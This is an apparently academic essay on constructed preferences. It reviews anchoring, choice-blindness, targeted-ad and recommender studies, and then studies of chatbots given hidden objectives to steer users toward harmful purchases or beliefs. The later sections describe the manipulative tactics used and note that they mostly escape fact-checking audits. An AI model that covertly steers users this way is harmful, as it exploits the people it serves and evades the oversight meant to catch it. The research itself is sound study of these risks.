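*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on how people value goods and simple experiences. In the first, 55 MBA students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and some Belgian chocolates. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could decide whether they actually bought the product, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

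Students with above-median numbers stated prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the others did, depending on the product. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet over 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. The term "coherent arbitrariness" in the title refers to this pattern, in which the overall level of the prices is arbitrary but the prices are consistent with each other.

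Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a better one, and someone asks whether she would buy the ordinary bottle for $25. That price is within her range, so she could answer either way. If she says yes, for whatever reason, she will remember her answer and price both bottles above $25, with the better one higher. In *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) also note that such arbitrary influences can last through a longer series of decisions and produce stable patterns in a market. An observer who saw only the later prices would think they came from settled preferences.

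Adaptive utility requires more than a consistent ranking of preferences, because its recommendations also depend on the size of the possible gains and losses. The students ranked similar goods consistently, but they apparently had no settled view of how much money a good was worth to them.

The result could also mean that a student had a definite value for the keyboard without knowing what it was, and that the number moved her belief about that value. If so, θ exists, but the assumption that she updates by Bayes' rule fails, because she knew that the number gave no information about keyboards.

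The second experiment made this reading harder to defend by letting people experience what they were pricing. 132 people at MIT, mostly students, listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream over headphones. The experimenters asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked another whether they would for 50 cents, and mentioned no price to a third. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound, over nine trials with real payments and real noise.

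On average, the group that had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents, the group that had considered 10 cents asked for 40, and the group with no price asked for 44. All three groups knew what the sound was like, and the paper reports that the effect persisted with further experience. Participants could still have been sure how unpleasant the sound was but unsure how to price it.

Later attempts to repeat these results suggest that they are less general than they first looked. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) used the same method and found very weak effects with common goods and none with simple lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) tested annoying sounds again and found weaker evidence than the original experiment. Arbitrary numbers may sometimes greatly change the prices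 people state, but we can't assume that they usually do.

### Would you pay, or should we pay you?

*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) tested whether people know if they would rather have an experience or avoid it. A person could know this about an evening, for example, even if she was unsure how much it was worth to her. The title refers to Mark Twain's hero, who has to whitewash a fence and acts as if it is a rare treat until his friends pay him to let them do it.

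In the first experiment, 146 students at Berkeley heard that their professor would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. Half were asked, hypothetically, whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if they were paid $2. All then learned that the reading would be free and said whether they wanted an email with the time and place. Of those who had first considered paying, 35 per cent wanted to come, compared with 8 per cent of those who had first considered being paid.

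The students may have taken the first question as a clue that the reading was good if the professor talked about charging for it, or bad if he talked about paying people to come. The third experiment, with 81 students at MIT, was designed to remove this clue. The professor first read aloud from the poem for about a minute. Each student then got a sheet with both questions printed on it and answered the one chosen by the last digit of their social security number, so they could see that the choice was random.

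| Students | Would attend for free, if the first question was about paying | Would attend for free, if the first question was about being paid |
|---|---|---|
| 146 at Berkeley | 35% | 8% |
| 81 at MIT, after hearing a sample | 49% | 9% |

Because the assignment was effectively random, the gap of 40 percentage points at MIT suggests that at least 40 students in 100 would have given the opposite answer about attending a free reading if they had started with the other question. But the first question had limited influence. Even among the students who first considered paying, about half would not attend for free, and the group on average wanted to be paid $1.13 to attend, compared with $4.46 for the group that first considered being paid.

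Another experiment at MIT, with 164 students, showed why such preferences can look settled from outside. The students were first asked to consider either paying for a poetry reading or being paid to listen to one. They then priced readings of one, three and six minutes. Those who had considered paying offered more for longer readings, and those who had considered being paid demanded more. Each group's prices were sensible when viewed alone, although one group treated the poetry as a good and the other as a burden.

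Ariely and colleagues conclude that the students had no prior sense of whether the reading would be good or bad. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit others. After a minute of Whitman, the students could still be unsure whether they would enjoy the next fifteen, so the question may have changed their beliefs about a taste they already had. Or the question about paying may have made them think of the pleasures of a reading, and the one about being paid, of the boredom. In that case, Dietrich and List's model would explain the answers without any change in the weighing relation.

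The way the experimenters collected answers also hid some of the uncertainty. At MIT, each student had to say yes or no at 21 prices, from receiving $10 to paying $10, so even a student with no settled view would have produced a precise value. None of the three experiments asked students whether they could compare the options at all, and none measured how much anyone enjoyed a reading.

We have other evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper about AI systems that shape what people want, reviews decades of it. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, even though the two rates give the same information. Their preferences between options also vary with whether they choose between them, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran infer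 that measuring a preference is itself a way of intervening in it.

That inference is reasonable for options people find hard to assess, but it doesn't show that all preferences are like this. Ariely and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. They also suspect that big decisions, such as where to live or whether to marry, are more open to arbitrary influence than the poetry reading, because each involves a long mixture of good and bad experiences.

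The assumption of a settled θ is therefore safer for the pottery user's Thursday swim than for the pottery class. She may end up keener on pottery if her assistant asks whether she would pay £10 to try it than if it asks whether she would try it if she were paid £10. The experiments don't show that she had a true preference that one of these questions distorted.

### Advertisements as news about oneself

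The second assumption, that people act on beliefs about their own tastes, has better support. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied online advertisements that companies choose based on a person's searches and purchases. She can learn something about herself from such an advertisement, even if it contains no message about her, because she can infer that the company thinks she is the type of person who would want the product.

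Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* describes four studies in which people who received targeted advertisements adjusted their view of themselves to fit what the advertisement implied. For example, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving an advertisement for a "green" product. Their new view then affected whether they intended to buy the product, as well as other related behaviour. One of the experiments involved 188 college students.

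The effect occurred only when people knew that the company had chosen the advertisement because of their own browsing, and when the targeting was at least moderately accurate, so that the label had a plausible connection with what they had done before. Both conditions make sense if people treat the advertisement as evidence, as Houlding's customer treats the carrot cake in the window.

The Conversation article *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, written for a general audience by the researchers behind the study, compares targeted advertisements to spoken labels. It describes a classic finding that people who hear themselves called "charitable" after making a donation are more likely to donate again. It explains both results by saying that people act consistently with who they believe they are.

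This explanation leaves open which theory of choice applies. A person who feels more environmentally conscious may expect more satisfaction from a green product, as in adaptive utility. Or she may buy it because not buying it would be unwelcome evidence that the flattering label is wrong, as in self-signalling. The experimenters randomised the advertisement rather than the self-image, so the advertisement might have changed people's self-image and separately changed their intentions by another route. An intention to buy is also weaker evidence than a purchase.

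Recommenders can predict how many stars a person will give something. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether such predictions affect how people rate something after experiencing it. In two laboratory experiments, participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched the programme and then rated it. A third experiment used jokes. The researchers had manipulated the predictions, and participants' ratings moved towards them.

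The influence depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so having a high or low number in mind can't fully explain it. The social security numbers were different, because nobody had any reason to trust them. This result suggests that a system gains influence over people's reported tastes by being right often enough for them to believe it.

These participants rated the programme after watching it, so they should have known whether they enjoyed it. A high prediction may have made them enjoy it more, as people may enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive. Or it may have left their enjoyment unchanged but led them to misjudge it. We can't tell which, because the ratings are our only measure of enjoyment.

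The difference matters to a system that learns from ratings. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but the system shows her a prediction of 4.5 and her rating moves a third of the way towards it, to 3.5. The system now measures its error as 1 star instead of 1.5, so it looks more accurate than if it had not shown her the prediction. If she really enjoyed the programme more, 3.5 is the correct rating. If she only thought she did, the extra half star is an error caused by the system's own prediction, and the system learns from it.

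### False evidence about an earlier choice

The third assumption is the hardest to test, because experimenters have to give people false beliefs about their own preferences and then see whether the preferences change to match. Swedish psychologists did this by deceiving people about what they had chosen.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call the failure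 to notice these swaps choice blindness.

People may miss a swap without changing their preference, so in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had participants choose again from the same pairs of faces and rate how attractive each face was. Participants detected at most a third of the swaps. In the second round, they were more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected if the experimenter had presented it as their choice. They also rated these faces as more attractive, even when they saw each face on its own at the end.

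This design avoids a problem with older research on choice. Kanwal and Tran describe the standard finding that people value an option more after choosing it and value the alternative less. But suppose someone gives two records the same rating, chooses one and then rates it higher. She may have liked it slightly more all along, and her choice only revealed the difference. In the 2014 experiment, people had turned down the faces that gained, so an existing preference for those faces can't explain the gain.

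Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) applied the method to politics in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In the first of two experiments, 140 people stated their views on political issues, and the researchers secretly altered some answers to show the opposite position. Participants were then asked to confirm their answers, and some also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers.

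The participants rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Both times, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for the altered position. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these results. In that experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the changes, but people more involved in politics did not.

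These experiments are the closest we have to showing a belief that makes itself true. The participants started with a false belief about what they preferred, and a week later that belief was closer to the truth. On a simple reading, the false feedback changed θ.

But false feedback can also change later choices while θ stays fixed. Suppose the pottery user has forgotten most of her earlier impressions and gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.45, so she would swim. Her assistant shows her a false record of her choosing pottery last spring. She thinks she would have made that choice with probability 0.7 if θ = 1 and 0.4 if θ = 0. Her posterior is then 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.22), or about 0.59, and she chooses pottery. Her conclusion is sensible given the record, and she may keep drawing it for as long as she believes the record.

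This remains possible even though the shift lasted a week, because a false belief can last that long too. Arguing for a position makes the shift larger, which also fits both explanations. Someone who argues for a tax increase may talk herself into wanting one, or she may take her own fluent arguments as evidence that she already wanted one.

Research on choice and preference gives some support to the belief-based explanation. According to Kanwal and Tran, choosing changes later preferences most often when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain, and it does so through learning and inference. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which hard choices led to lasting changes in how the brain represents value. Those changes could reflect a new preference or a new belief about an existing one.

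The experimenters could learn more by revealing the false feedback and measuring the attitude again some weeks later. If a participant drops the position once she knows she never held it, her θ was probably the same throughout. If she keeps it, either the false feedback changed θ or the reasons she invented have persuaded her on their merits.

### Chatbots with hidden objectives

The experiments so far used questionnaires, card tricks and advertisements. An AI assistant can also learn about a person in conversation and answer her doubts. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how far a chatbot with a hidden objective can shift people's decisions.

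The researchers recruited 233 people through the Chinese social media platform WeChat and the research site Prolific. Each participant worked through three scenarios about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario described a user's situation and needs and offered four options, one designed to suit the user and three designed to harm her. In the purchase scenarios, for example, one harmful option was a product that probably didn't exist, and another had a low initial price but required a subscription that would exceed her budget.

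Participants rated the four options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated the options again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to help the user. Another had instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and earned 100 points if the user chose it, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same objective as the second, plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

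| Share of cases in which the participant moved | Helpful chatbot | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To the good option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| To a harmful option, emotional difficulties | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the good option, emotional difficulties | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, with 35.8 per cent for the helpful chatbot and 62.3 per cent for the one with only a hidden objective. In both sets of figures, the hidden objective made harmful moves much more common. These moves include switches between harmful options, so some people who made them had not started with the good option.

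The list of strategies barely increased the number of harmful moves, but it did make people more suspicious about purchases. In the purchase scenarios, 29 per cent of those who used the chatbot with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent of those who used the one without them. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10 per cent noticed any such signs with either chatbot. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

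The manipulation rarely relied on invented facts. In the purchase scenarios, the chatbot with strategies fabricated information in only 3.9 per cent of its replies. It more often appealed to pleasure or diverted attention from a drawback. An auditor who checked every factual claim could therefore have missed most of the manipulation.

An important limitation of the experiment as a test of our models is that participants were choosing for an imagined user whose needs and budget were stated in the scenario, so the equivalent of θ was printed on the screen. This lets us tell when someone ended up with an option that didn't suit the user, which is hard to establish when people choose for themselves. But the results show how well people match options to known needs, not whether a chatbot can change what people think they themselves would like. The second ratings also came straight after the conversation,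 so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

### How far do conversations move beliefs?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied a setting closer to everyday use. They had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom choose a practical question they could imagine asking a chatbot, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the statement again.

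The researchers varied whether the chatbot used a profile of the participant and whether it had a hidden incentive. Some incentives were harmful, such as one to make participants more dependent on the chatbot, and others were meant to benefit them. Two control groups talked to a chatbot with no hidden incentive.

Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction across all groups, including the controls, so this figure does not isolate the effect of manipulation. The median change, with direction included, was close to zero. A better indication of manipulation is that a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the belief it favoured. A smaller replication with 115 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced almost the same average change of 15.8 points.

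Shen and colleagues also tested whether nine automated measures from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion could identify the conversations that moved people most. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of the change, and the correlation was only 0.14. Detecting tactics isn't enough to measure influence, because manipulative language can leave a person unmoved and a conversation with no obvious tactic can move her a long way.

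Language models were not very good at forecasting the change either. GPT-4o did best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes and were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for a prediction that nobody would change. Adding the participant's personality, values and background did not reliably help. A system would need to predict people's responses better than this to choose its messages as precisely as the prosecutor chooses his tests, although it could still influence them crudely.

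Most of the statements participants rated were claims about the world, such as that companies generally act in users' best interests or that paid mental health tools work better than free practices. One statement, that overworking can improve life outcomes, depends partly on values. But participants rated whether it holds in general, and someone can believe it does without wanting to overwork. The experiment measured participants' beliefs right after the conversation, not their choices.

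The same is true of the beliefs in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, who adapted the method to test their warning interface. People who used the interface moved less towards the chatbot's objective, and they also thought the advice was more biased and less useful for deciding what to do. We don't know whether a similar warning would protect a user's beliefs about her own tastes. She can't look up whether she would love pottery the way she can look up whether paid apps work better than free ones.

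Shen and colleagues suggest that future studies could also measure behaviour, for example by asking what people would be willing to pay. This would raise the keyboard problem again, because questions about price may themselves change people's valuations. If they do, researchers need a comparison group that answers the same questions in the same order without having talked to the manipulative chatbot.

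### Value judgements in real conversations

All these participants knew they were in a study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their own purposes. They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to look for conversations that could distort a person's picture of reality, or lead her to make value judgements that were not authentically her own or act in ways that did not fit her values.

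Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were much more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some conversations, the assistant passed definitive moral judgements on people the user described. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that the user appeared to send word for word. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so training a system on those ratings could make this behaviour more likely.

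A rate below one in a thousand can still amount to many people when an assistant has millions of users. But the study measured the potential for distortion, which the researchers inferred from transcripts. If a user asks whether her partner is selfish and accepts the assistant's verdict, the transcript can't show whether she already thought so, what she would have concluded alone, or whether she still thinks so a month later. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to different assistants, so they can't say how much of any change the assistant caused.

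### What nobody has measured yet

The table compares what the three studies of conversational AI measured.

| Study | Beliefs about the world | Beliefs about one's own preferences | Choices | Lasting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Not separately | No | Yes, but for an imagined user | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, right after the conversation | No | No | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of distortion in transcripts | Signs that users adopted the assistant's value judgements | Signs that users acted on its advice | No |

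Researchers have some evidence of lasting effects on beliefs about the world. Shen and colleagues cite a study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Strandberg and colleagues tracked people's political attitudes for a week, but their study did not involve an AI. None of the three studies in the table asked people how much they expected to enjoy something, let an assistant change that expectation, and then tracked what they chose and how much they enjoyed it.

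Such an experiment could be run with something like pottery. Researchers could recruit people who have never tried it and have an assistant tell a randomly chosen half that they would love it. They would ask everyone how much they expected to enjoy a class, then let them choose between a class and a familiar alternative. Whatever people chose, they would all get several free classes, so that those who hadn't wanted to try pottery also had a chance to enjoy it. After the last class, the researchers would reveal that the assistant's claim had been assigned at random. Some months later, they would offer the same choice again.

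If the claim raised expectations and enrolments but the two halves enjoyed the classes equally, the assistant had changed beliefs about θ but not θ itself. If the people who heard the claim also reported enjoying the classes more, their belief might have increased their enjoyment, or they might have reported what they expected to feel, as the television viewers may have done. If this group still had a stronger preference for pottery months after the researchers withdrew the claim, that would be better evidence that θ had changed.

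The researchers would also need to avoid asking some participants about pottery in advance, because asking a person with no settled view how much she would enjoy a class might be enough to give her one.
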